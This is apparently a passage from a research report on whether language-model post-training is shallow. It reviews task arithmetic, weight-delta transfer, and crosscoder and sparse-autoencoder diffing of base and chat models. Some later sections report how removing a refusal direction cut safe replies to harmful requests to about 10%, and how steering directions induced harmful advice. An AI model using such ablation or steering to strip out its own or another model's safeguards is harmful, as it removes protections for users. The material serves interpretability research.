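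Even a perfectly steady effect isn't enough to make a weight difference a separate module. For example, a different model has the output $w \cdot x = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and a developer wants a higher output on the input (1, 0). Post-training finds the delta (2, 0), which also raises the output on the unrelated input (1, 1) by 2, a change the developer never intended.

| Base weights | Input | Output before | Output after adding (2, 0) |
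|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0), target | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1), unrelated | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 3) | (1, 0), target | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 3) | (1, 1), unrelated | 4 | 6 |

The gain and the side effect both transfer exactly to the new base. A transfer experiment that tested only the target input would show the delta recovering 100% of the gain but would not detect the side effect.

Trained deltas also add up for another reason. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), shows that under standard assumptions a fine-tuning delta approximates a gradient step, which changes the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the model's error on the task. The gradient of a sum of two losses is the sum of their gradients, so adding two deltas resembles a training step on both datasets at once. Developers routinely train on mixed datasets, and they don't take the success of that training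 as proof that the model stores what it learned from each dataset separately.

### A stricter test than additivity

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define a property that comes much closer to what people mean by a module. They worked with CLIP, a family of vision models trained to match images with captions, and fine-tuned it separately on eight classification tasks, including car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Each task $t$ has a domain $D_t$, the set of inputs that belong to it, and the domains don't overlap. With $\tau_t$ for the delta from task $t$ and $\alpha_t$ for the strength at which someone adds it, the model has the property if

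$$f\Big(x;\ \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\ \theta_0 + \alpha_t \tau_t) & \text{if } x \in D_t \\ f(x;\ \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ is in none of the domains.} \end{cases}$$

On a photo of a car, only the car delta affects the output. On an image outside all eight tasks, the output is the same as before any deltas were added. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this property weight disentanglement and prove that it is equivalent to writing the model as a sum of local functions, each of which is zero outside its own domain. The dot-product model above lacks this property, because its output on the unrelated input should have stayed at 2. The model from earlier in the report that uses its new facts only after a password would have it, even though its delta is large. Disentanglement does not require small weight changes, and the local functions can depend on the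 weights in any way.

The measure is the number of inputs from two tasks on which the model with both deltas predicts something different from the model with only the relevant delta. This counts changed answers, much like the flips in the compression studies, but it covers only inputs from those two tasks, not other images.

They first checked whether the Taylor argument fully explained the results for CLIP. If fine-tuning had stayed in the "linear regime", where the gradient term describes the network well, the fine-tuned deltas should work about as well in a first-order approximation of the network as in the network itself. They didn't. In the smallest of three CLIP models, adding all eight deltas raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4% in the real network, but only to 57.1% in the approximation. Deltas can therefore add up outside the linear regime, and their small size alone doesn't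 explain why they add up in CLIP. The Taylor argument still shows that additivity doesn't prove there is a module, but a defender of modules can fairly ask what else makes deltas add up in real networks.

Their control experiment with untrained networks is the most useful evidence on this question. They fine-tuned the first-order approximation itself, so the effects of different deltas on the output add exactly by construction. Starting from the pretrained weights of the smallest CLIP model, eight such deltas together gave 76.5% average accuracy, compared with 71.4% from ordinary fine-tuning. Starting from random weights, the single-task models averaged 27.8%, and the sum of their deltas scored 3.8%, no better than the untrained network's 5.3%. Additivity was exact in both cases, but only the deltas from the pretrained model could be combined without badly interfering with each other. This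 is the dot-product example at the scale of a real network. The single-task models that started from random weights were poor, so there was less accuracy to lose, but summing their deltas still reduced it to chance.

In the pretrained models, the separation was partial. With ordinary fine-tuning, the combined model kept between 76.5% and 88.8% of the single-task accuracy, and larger models kept more. Interference grew when the strengths went above 1. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also subtracted deltas to make the model forget a task, choosing the strength so that accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark, stayed at or above 95% of its original level. In the smallest model, average accuracy on the forgotten task fell from 48.4% to 24.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.4% to 60.7%. This result supports separability, and it includes a check on an unrelated task, which the subtraction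 of the reasoning vector lacked.

In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose that weight disentanglement arises when a model uses different internal features for different tasks. If the model's answers about cars don't depend on the features it uses for digits, changing the digit features can't affect those answers. The researchers prove that this condition is sufficient, but only under the first-order approximation. They also say that it rarely holds in practice, because distinct tasks tend to share features.

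They therefore added a penalty to fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight update to be at right angles to one another. In the smallest CLIP model, the accuracy of the eight deltas combined rose from 70.3% to 73.4%, and the share of single-task accuracy that the combined model kept rose from 77.6% to 93.9%. Dividing combined accuracy by the share kept suggests that the accuracy of the single-task models fell from around 91% to around 78%, so much of the apparent gain in separation may come from weaker single-task models. The proof that the penalty works also relies partly on the penalty keeping the deltas small, which is the Taylor condition again.

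### A domain that covers nearly every prompt

The CLIP definition works because a developer can say which images belong to a task, but the natural domain of an assistant's post-training is every prompt a user might send. With one delta and a domain that covers all inputs, the definition reduces to $f(x; \theta_0 + \alpha\tau) = f(x; \theta_0 + \alpha\tau)$. Any change satisfies this equation, including one that ruins the model's arithmetic.

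Narrowing the domain helps a little. A researcher could treat chat-format prompts as inside the domain and plain text as outside it, then check whether the post-trained model continues plain text as its base model would. This test is sensible, but it would not show whether the model can still recall facts or do arithmetic in a chat, where people use it.

Combining several deltas adds another problem, since the definition assumes that domains don't overlap. An anatomy question is in the domains of both the medical delta and the general assistant delta. When Cao and colleagues mixed the two at half strength, both acted on the same question, and the definition does not specify what the right answer would be.

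Weight disentanglement separates the effects of weight differences by input, so it does not test the shallow view's claim that post-training changes some functions and leaves others intact. A question about the capital of Australia, for example, uses both factual recall and the habit of answering questions. To test whether post-training changed only the habit, a researcher would have to list the functions that should be unchanged and check them question by question. This is difficult because a base model's answers may be marked wrong only for their form, as the Llama scores on GSM8K suggest. The researcher would first need to draw out the base model's ability another way, such as by putting worked examples in the prompt.

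### What near-zero cosines show

Another argument for modules comes from the geometry of the deltas. If each delta is treated as one long list of numbers, the cosine similarity of two deltas is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal). Cao and colleagues hypothesise that the weights store distinct clusters of information in mutually orthogonal subspaces, and that deltas are more alike when their training data are more alike.

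Cao and colleagues' evidence comes from comparing post-trained Llama models. The delta of an 8B model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1 had a cosine close to zero with the delta of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. R1-style models and the medical model gave similarly low values. By contrast, the deltas of Llama 3 Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct were notably similar, which they attribute to shared training data. They also found larger changes in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, than in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. They infer that a significant portion of what post-training teaches is stored in the feed-forward layers.

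But two unrelated deltas will have a cosine very close to 0 whether or not the network has any modules. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages 0 and typically deviates from it by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and roughly 0.00001 in the 7.6 billion dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B. The similarity between the two Llama Instruct deltas is the surprising result, and shared data is a plausible explanation for it.

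The cosine expected by chance is harder to estimate for real deltas. Training concentrates its changes in relatively few directions, as Crisostomi argues from the structure of gradients. The effective number of dimensions is therefore much smaller than the number of weights, and unrelated deltas could have larger cosines than the formula gives. A fair baseline would use vectors with the same layer-by-layer structure as the real deltas. Cao and colleagues do not provide such a baseline for their hypothesis.

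Even exact orthogonality would not prevent interference. In the product model, doubling one weight and doubling the other are orthogonal changes, yet their effects do not sum. Liu and colleagues state the relevant condition precisely. To first order, the delta $\tau_j$ from task $j$ leaves an input $x$ of another task alone if

$$\tau_j \cdot \nabla f(x; \theta_0) = 0.$$

To leave the other task's outputs unchanged, the delta has to be orthogonal to the model's gradient on that task's inputs. Its angle to the other task's delta matters only indirectly. Even a small cosine between the delta and the gradient can matter if the vectors are long. With hypothetical but plausible numbers, a delta of length 23 and a gradient of length 50 with a cosine of 0.01 would move the output by 23 × 50 × 0.01 = 11.5, a very large change for a logit.

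Liu and colleagues argue that orthogonal deltas interfere less, and the cosines between their CLIP deltas fell as merging improved. Their proof relies on each task's delta pointing roughly along the gradient on that task's own inputs. Where that holds, a low cosine is a useful sign of low interference. It is much less clear that it holds for a delta produced by several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mixed data.

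### Orthogonal deltas that do the same job

The clearest evidence against inferring separate functions from orthogonality comes from diffusion language models. An ordinary, or autoregressive, language model writes from left to right. A diffusion language model starts from a row of masked positions and fills them in over many steps, in a flexible order. Developers often make one by further training an autoregressive base model to generate this way. In *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (October 2026), Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues tested whether the autoregressive model's post-training deltas still work after that conversion.

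In a controlled experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and its diffusion descendant Dream-7B on the same 100,000 maths examples, and a pair of coding models on 100,000 coding examples. The weight changes in the autoregressive and diffusion models were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.009 for maths and 0.016 for coding. Yet adding the autoregressive model's weight changes to the diffusion base model recovered a large part of the gain from training the diffusion model directly, or even exceeded it. Nearly orthogonal weight changes therefore don't necessarily hold separate functions.

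Qin and colleagues then ran the diffusion base model on the same half-finished texts with and without each delta, and compared how the deltas changed the final-layer representations. The two deltas were very different, but the changes they caused were far more alike, and more alike than when the researchers used a random vector of matching length, mean and variance.

The results with publicly released models were more varied. At the strength that worked best on one chosen benchmark, the delta of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised the GSM8K score of Dream-7B, a diffusion model, from 66.5% to 81.7%. This was 92% of the gain from Dream-7B's own post-training, which reached 83.0%. On AIME 2024, a hard maths competition, a reasoning delta from Qwen3-8B raised another diffusion model from 5.8% to 21.2%, only 23% of the gain from that model's own post-training, which reached 71.7%. For a third model, DiffuCoder,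 the best strength was 0.1, and two of three coding scores fell slightly.

The paper also comes close to the question-by-question comparison that the Llama experiments lack. Qin and colleagues took maths problems that the diffusion base model had failed and sorted them by whether the transferred model, the natively post-trained model, both or neither could solve them. The two models solved overlapping but distinct sets. The analysis leaves out any problems that the base model solved but the transferred model fails.

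When Qin and colleagues transferred deltas in the opposite direction, that kind of damage was visible in the total scores. Adding the post-training delta of a 3-billion-parameter diffusion model, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, to its autoregressive ancestor raised the instruction-following score from 45.4% to 55.7% but lowered the competition maths score from 60.2% to 35.0%. Dream-7B's delta likewise improved instruction following in Qwen2.5-7B and lowered its GSM8K score by 6.5 points. Qin and colleagues suggest that the autoregressive delta works after conversion because the diffusion model inherits most of what that delta acts on, whereas the diffusion delta may depend on changes from conversion that the ancestor lacks. The problem with premise 2 is that a delta's effect depends on the particular model it is added to. Transferring a weight delta in any of these experiments also requires the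 donor and recipient to share a pretrained ancestor.

The size of the changes also matters. Qin and colleagues measured the length of each change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Change | Length |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on code, after instruction tuning (AceCoder) | 0.68 |
| Instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-7B | 23 |
| Instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 87 |
| Reasoning post-training of Qwen3-8B | 189 |
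| Conversion of Qwen2.5-7B into Dream-7B | 729 |
| Continued pretraining of Qwen2.5-7B on code | 1,604 |
| Continued pretraining of Qwen2.5-7B on maths | 1,877 |

They describe the continued-pretraining deltas as 70 to 82 times as large as the post-training ones, but that ratio uses the smallest instruction-tuning delta in the table. The continued-pretraining deltas are about 18 times as large as the code model's instruction-tuning delta and 8 to 10 times as large as the reasoning delta, so post-training changes aren't always tiny.

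The large deltas did not transfer. Adding the maths delta at full strength cut Dream-7B's GSM8K score from 76.6% to zero. Scaled to a twentieth, the delta had a length of about 94, close to that of the code model's instruction tuning, and the score was 74.8%, slightly below the unmodified model's. Small size may therefore let effects add up without making them useful. The code delta also cut its recipient's score to zero, but that recipient was already descended from the code model, so the test added the same pretraining twice.

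These results fit the Taylor argument, since the smaller changes add up and the very large ones break the model. They fit less well with the view that transfer depends on how self-contained a skill is, because a maths specialism seems at least as self-contained as general helpfulness. But the size of the conversion to diffusion favours the defender. The conversion was about 32 times as large as the instruction-tuning delta, and a purely local approximation gives no reason to expect the delta to survive such a large change. Some of the structure that pretraining built, and that the delta uses, must have come through the conversion intact.

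### Dissociations without modules

Neuropsychologists have been making this kind of inference for longer. If one patient loses ability A and keeps ability B, and another loses B and keeps A, the pair is a double dissociation, which researchers have often taken as evidence that the brain has a separate module for each ability. For instance, some patients with brain damage read concrete words such as "table" better than abstract words such as "truth", and others show the reverse.

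David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) examined a simulated neural network that pronounced words by way of their meaning. Damage at one site impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage at another site did the reverse. The network had no component for either kind of word, though anyone who saw only the reading scores would have inferred two modules. Its parts had specialised to some degree, but their specialisations did not match the categories in the test.

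The evidence for Zbeeb and colleagues' reasoning vector follows a similar pattern, since adding the vector raised a score and subtracting it lowered the score. The parallel is loose, because a lesion removes something, while a delta shifts weights that the model still uses. But the same caution applies, because a change can affect one test much more than another when the two depend on shared machinery to different degrees. "Reasoning" or "alignment" may therefore describe the test rather than any part of the network.

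### The case for partial separation

A defender can reply that these arguments show only what additivity fails to prove, whereas researchers have measured disentanglement. This is a strong reply. The CLIP deltas added up outside the linear regime, subtracting a delta removed much of the model's ability on one task with little loss of accuracy on ImageNet, and the contrast between pretrained and random weights shows that pretraining lets skills coexist. Someone who sees post-training as a light addition to a pretrained model would expect these results.

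The result also holds outside CLIP. Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024), in *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, found disentanglement in all the vision models they tested, whether trained on labelled images, on reconstructing masked images, or by other methods without captions. It was weaker in the models trained without labels, and it grew with model size. If the same trend holds for language models, today's much larger systems could be more separable than small experiments suggest.

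The success of addition in the same study is weak evidence about whether a full-strength delta behaves as a module. Adding deltas improved accuracy by only 2 to 3 points over a much simpler method, which freezes the pretrained network and trains a new final layer for each task. For one pretraining method, it gave no improvement. In the models where adding deltas helped, the best strengths were between 0.05 and 0.15, so the combined models were still very close to the pretrained one. The results do support the shallow view on one point, because the pretrained features were already enough to get most of the accuracy.

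All of this evidence also comes from image classification with clearly separate tasks, where classifying a traffic sign never requires the skill of reading satellite images. The nearest equivalent in a language model would be a delta with a bounded subject, such as the medical one. A researcher could choose a set of questions unrelated to medicine in advance, add the delta, and count how many answers change.

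## Comparing the internal features of base and post-trained models

The shallow view also predicts that the base and post-trained models have similar representations until the last few layers. Researchers test this through model diffing, which means running both models on the same text and comparing their representations. Post-training may have added new concepts, made the model use existing concepts in new situations, or changed the directions that represent those concepts. New concepts would be the clearest evidence against the shallow view. Much of the evidence is about existing concepts used in new situations, which are harder to classify as shallow or not.

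### Dictionaries of features

A single number in a token's representation, also called its activation vector, rarely has a clear meaning, because the model seems to store more concepts than it has numbers and to spread each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $h(x)$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

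$$h(x) \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, $f_j(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active on the token, and $b$ is a constant. Nearly all the strengths are zero on any one token, and the full list of strengths is called the code. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the activation vector has 1,152 numbers, and the public dictionaries for it have between 16,384 and 262,144 features. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, so a label such as "jokes" is an interpretation. The sum never matches the activation exactly, and the difference is called the reconstruction error.

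The simplest comparison applies one fixed dictionary to a model before and after training. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) did this with four copies of the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B, each fine-tuned on a different task. The table gives the cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned models, for the raw activations and for the codes from the largest dictionary.

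| Fine-tuning task | Raw activations, layer 7 | Raw activations, layer 22 | Codes, layer 7 | Codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The raw activations barely change, and they change most in the later layer, as Zhao and colleagues also found. This seems to support the shallow view, but a cosine close to 1 can still mean a fairly large change. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.96, the length of their difference is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.04}$, or about 28%, of that length.

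The codes have the opposite problem, since a dictionary can exaggerate small changes. It sets a feature to zero unless its raw value passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1.0 and fine-tuning lowers a raw value from 1.05 to 0.95, the feature becomes zero in the code although the activation has hardly changed. Moving the activations in random directions by the same distance that fine-tuning moved them would show how much of the fall to 0.557 comes from this effect.

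Chopra also looked for the main directions in which the activations moved. In layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation in the change, depending on the task. In layer 22, the top direction accounted for 17% to 33%. The early change was therefore close to one-dimensional, which supports the claim that fine-tuning is low-dimensional, at least in that part of the network. The same analysis counts against separability, because features on unrelated subjects changed in every task. This result depends on the accuracy of a language model that labeled the features "related" or "unrelated".

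*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports a similarly concentrated change. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths reasoning problems and found that a small subset of the features at layer 25 shifted much more than the rest. They set the most shifted features to zero, measured accuracy on a maths test, and concluded that these features are tied to specific abilities. Both this experiment and Chopra's began with instruction-tuned models, so they show that the changes from further fine-tuning can be sparse but provide little evidence about the larger step from base model to assistant.

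### One code and two decoders

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models at once. Its encoder takes both models' activations on the same token and produces one shared code. Two decoders then use that code to rebuild the two activations:

$$h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} \qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x) \approx b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

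Each feature therefore has one strength on a given token but two directions, one per model. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink towards zero length. Researchers measure this with the relative decoder norm, which compares the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

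A feature scores 0.5 if its base and chat directions are equally long, 0.75 if the base direction is half as long as the chat direction, and 1 if the base direction has zero length. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) calls a feature chat-only if it scores 0.9 or more, so its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Features between 0.4 and 0.6 count as shared, and those at 0.1 or less count as base-only.

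The measure does not depend on the angle between the two directions. A feature whose base and chat directions were equally long but at right angles would score 0.5 and count as shared, even though the two models would represent the concept differently.

### How a penalty produced false chat-only features

Earlier work with crosscoders found features with almost no direction in the base model, and researchers suggested that fine-tuning had introduced these concepts. Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, training a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer using a mixture of web text and conversations. They looked for two ways the crosscoder's training method could create such features.

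The original crosscoder keeps its code sparse with an L1 penalty on each active feature, proportional to the feature's strength times the sum of its two decoder lengths. The first problem is that this penalty can erase a weak base direction. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1.0 to the chat activation and one of length 0.3 to the base activation. Suppose the feature's strength is 1, the penalty is 0.4 per unit of decoder length, and the rest of the loss is half the squared reconstruction error. The loss is then lowest when each decoder length is the true length minus 0.4, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction gets a length of 0.6 and the base direction gets zero, so the feature scores 1.0 and looks exclusive to the chat model, even though the base model also has the concept. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

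They call the second problem latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same direction of length 1, at strength $\alpha$. The L1 penalty for one shared feature is $\alpha(1 + 1) = 2\alpha$. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature with that same direction reconstruct the activations equally well, and their total penalty is $\alpha(1 + 0) + \alpha(0 + 1)$, which is also $2\alpha$. Because the loss doesn't favor the shared feature, the L1 crosscoder can split one common concept into two features that each seem exclusive to one model.

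The alternative, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty on length with a limit on the number of active features. It keeps only the most active features in each batch of text, about 100 per token in these experiments. This removes the direct pressure to shorten a useful base direction, and two features for one concept both count toward the limit.

To find which chat-only features were false, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each feature's chat direction best explained the base model's activations, did the same for the chat model, and divided the first amount by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. The table gives their counts for five pairs of models, with a feature counted as false if its ratio was above 0.6.

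| Starting model and later version | Chat-only or tuned-only features, L1 | False, L1 | Same label, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base to chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base to chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base to chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, to medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

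These counts favour the shallow view. With the better method, only 134 of 73,728 features in Gemma, about 0.2%, were exclusive to the chat model. The L1 crosscoder overstated the number of new concepts many times over.

The number 134 depends on the cutoff, however. When Minder and colleagues used the ratio test itself to count features, 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder had ratios below 0.2, and 979, still only 1.3% of the dictionary, had ratios below 0.4. The corresponding counts for the L1 crosscoder were 13 and 201. So the BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer features labeled chat-only but more that passed the stricter test.

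The features outside the chat-only group fit the shallow view less well. About 11,000 of them fall outside all three bands. This suggests that many concepts are in both models at noticeably different strengths, although some of these features may never activate. Among the 62,373 shared features, only 61% had base and chat directions with a cosine above 0.9. Some of the lower cosines are probably noise in features that are rarely active, but a shared label clearly does not mean that post-training left a feature's direction unchanged.

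### What the chat-only features do

Most of the 134 features have recognisable meanings. Minder and colleagues found features for questions about the model's own feelings, for false statements by the user, for missing information, and for the length of answer the user wants. Several concern refusal and have different triggers. One responds to "How to build a bomb?" but not to a remark about disliking French people, while another does the reverse.

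These features also causally affect the model's responses. When Minder and colleagues artificially activated the bomb-type feature while the chat model read the question "How do I make cheese?", the model first declined, citing the need for specific knowledge and safety precautions, then gave some general information. Activating the other feature at five times its highest normal level led the model to warn about harmful stereotypes before discussing cheese.

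In a larger test, they took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the chat versions of selected features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the original chat model. Adding all the features reduced this divergence by 59% over whole replies and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. They also ranked the 3,176 features with the highest relative decoder norms. Over the early tokens, adding the upper half of this group reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the lower half reduced it by only 6%.

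The gap between the two models was more than three times as large in the early tokens of the reply as over the full reply, which fits the shift in opening words that Lin and colleagues reported. Much of the gap comes from the template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. About 40% of the chat-only features were mostly active on these markers. Copying the chat model's activations at the template tokens alone, with base activations everywhere else, worked as well as adding the upper half of the features, or slightly better. This is among the clearest support for the shallow view, since these markers are almost purely formatting. But the computation that determines whether the model refuses can also happen at these markers.

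The test also has two limits. First, the rest of the computation ran through the chat model's upper layers, so the test did not measure any changes there. Experiments that swap layers between models can better separate the effects of changes in the lower and upper layers. Second, the dictionary could not describe at least half of what the method could capture about a whole reply. When Minder and colleagues combined the base model's reconstruction with only the chat model's reconstruction error, they closed slightly more of the gap over full replies than the features did.

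They also note that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that post-training created from an old concept that the model now uses on different text, a limit that affects the whole debate. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active on different text, so they seem better described as the same concept used in new places than as a new concept.

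### Small changes that crosscoders miss

L1 crosscoders find too many features exclusive to one model, but BatchTopK crosscoders may find too few. Suppose one feature lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and another lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. A crosscoder that can use only one of them will favor the shared feature, because it lowers the total error by 1.2. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tested this preference on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two models. Every crosscoder design learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts, but usually also produced more false positives.

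The preference may not matter much for the Gemma count. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget, they found more chat-only features, but the extra ones tended to be cases of decoupling, and no more features passed the ratio test. The preference matters more for the zeros in the table. If a crosscoder finds no exclusive features after medical fine-tuning, either the fine-tuning added none or its changes were too small to be included in the budget.

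Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) looked for such small changes in *Delta-Crosscoder*. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that could differ between the models, and added a training objective that makes these features predict the difference between the two models' activations. They also included replies written by each model, so that the text reflected what fine-tuning had changed. They tried the method on ten models that earlier researchers had given a narrow quirk, such as a false belief about baking, a habit of risky financial advice, or a liking for cats learned from sequences of numbers.

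Kassem and colleagues found at least one feature in each of the ten fine-tuned models that changed the trained behaviour when they strengthened or weakened it. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders found such a feature in four or five of the ten, depending on the version. Fine-tuning had changed all ten models, so an ordinary crosscoder can miss a change that matters for behaviour. Kassem and colleagues also ran their method on two identical copies of a Llama model. Every feature had nearly equal decoder lengths in the two copies, which is good evidence that the method does not produce spurious differences.

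Kassem and colleagues' next experiment supports the shallow view. They added the directions they had found to the starting model, which had never had the narrow training. With the baking direction added, the starting model agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it otherwise rejected. The direction from the models trained on bad advice likewise made the starting model give harmful answers. They conclude that the harmful behaviour was a latent capability of the starting model.

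That conclusion is plausible for harmful advice, since pretraining text contains plenty of it. It is less well supported for the false belief, because the direction came from a dictionary fitted partly to the fine-tuned model and may itself have introduced the belief. The test shows that the starting model's later layers can act on the direction, but not that the model could produce it unaided. The cat model fits this reading, since the same treatment made the starting model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, without giving it a clear preference for cats. Most of the starting models were also instruction-tuned, so the experiment cannot show how much ordinary assistant behaviour was already in a base model.

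### Old features on new text

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that post-training mostly changes when a model uses the features it already has. They trained sparse autoencoders with 65,536 features each on the activations of six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them to the models' chat versions. If the chat models relied heavily on new concepts, these autoencoders should fail to reconstruct their activations accurately.

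A dictionary trained on the base model mostly still worked on the chat model. Switching from web text to conversations raised the share of the activations that the dictionary left unexplained by about 5%, even with the base model, and switching to the chat model added only another 2–3%, so the change of text increased the error more than the change of model. A dictionary trained directly on the chat model was about 9% better. In Qwen2.5 the losses were minimal, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. If they are right, a "base model" can already be quite close to an assistant, which would partly explain some of the transfer results with Qwen models.

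A simple explanation would be that the base and chat activations are almost the same. To rule this out, the researchers selected the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The remaining 83% or more support the shallow view, although a cosine of 0.9 still leaves room for a sizeable difference. On the selected tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in at least one, and got ratios from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, the two would share between 18 and 67 of them.

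This is good evidence that the two models use the dictionary differently on those tokens. But the researchers chose the tokens because the activations differed, so overlap was certain to fall somewhat. They also divided the dictionary's error on the chat activation by the distance between the chat and base activations, and got ratios from 0.3 to 0.7. A ratio below 1 means that the dictionary gets closer to the chat activation than the base activation does, but at 0.7 the error is still most of the size of the change under study. That error could contain a new feature, which this method would not find.

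Galichin and colleagues tested the idea on refusal, a behaviour that users notice. They compared the average activation of each feature in a middle-layer dictionary of Gemma 2 2B on harmful and harmless requests, and picked the 64 features that responded most to harm. They did this separately for the base and chat models, and only 5 features were on both lists. They then combined each set of features to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests.

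Removing the direction built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Removing the direction built from the base model's features cut it only to about 70%. Adding the chat direction to harmless requests produced refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% for the base direction. The chat model's refusals therefore depend on features that were already in a dictionary trained on the base model but were not among those the base model used most on harmful requests.

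The match with the true refusal direction was partial. At 64 features the cosine was 0.51, so the features accounted for about a quarter of the direction (the cosine squared). *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports closer matches for Gemma. A dictionary trained on a base model rebuilt the refusal direction with a cosine of 0.86, accounting for 74% of it. After further training on conversations, the same dictionary reached 0.98, or 96%. Most of the direction was therefore available in the base model's features. Chat training may have added the rest, or the base dictionary may have represented it poorly.

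Part of the difference between the base and chat models may also come from the prompts. Base models have no chat template, so Galichin and colleagues measured the chat model at the last template token and the base model at a line break after the request. Some features may be active in only one model because the text differed. Running both models on the same text would rule this out, but it would give the base model a format it may never have seen.

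Feature drift still poses a problem for a strict version of the shallow view. The post-trained model keeps the base model's concepts, which is consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, but a middle layer can activate different features on a harmful request only if its input or its computation has changed. In Gemma 2 2B this happened at layer 15 of 26, so a change confined to the final readout could not have caused it.

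## Experiments that swap layers or change the training data

Comparing the features of two models shows how they differ, but not which differences change their answers. A concept can become more active after post-training without affecting anything the model writes. To find causes, researchers move part of one model into the other, or change the training data, and check whether the behaviour changes.

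### Probes, stitching and patching

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a fact about the input, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe does well on new examples, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover that fact, but the model may not use it. Suppose a model's internal state is two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and its answer depends only on $h_1$. If $h_2$ is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, a probe can separate them perfectly even if the model's own answers are no better than guesses. Replacing $h_2$ with the value from another model would change no answers, but replacing $h_1$ could change all of them.

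Model stitching replaces whole layers in this way. A researcher takes the lower layers from a base model and the upper layers from its post-trained version, or the reverse, and runs the combination as one model. If a hybrid with base layers 1 to 8 and post-trained layers 9 to 32 behaves like the base model, the weight changes responsible for the post-trained behavior are probably in the first eight layers. The two parts fit together without conversion because both come from the same pretrained weights.

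Activation patching runs both models on the same prompt and replaces one model's activations with the other's, at chosen tokens and after a chosen layer, without changing the weights. This can locate a change by token as well as by layer. A token's activation can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so information about a text reaches the answer only through the tokens that follow the text.

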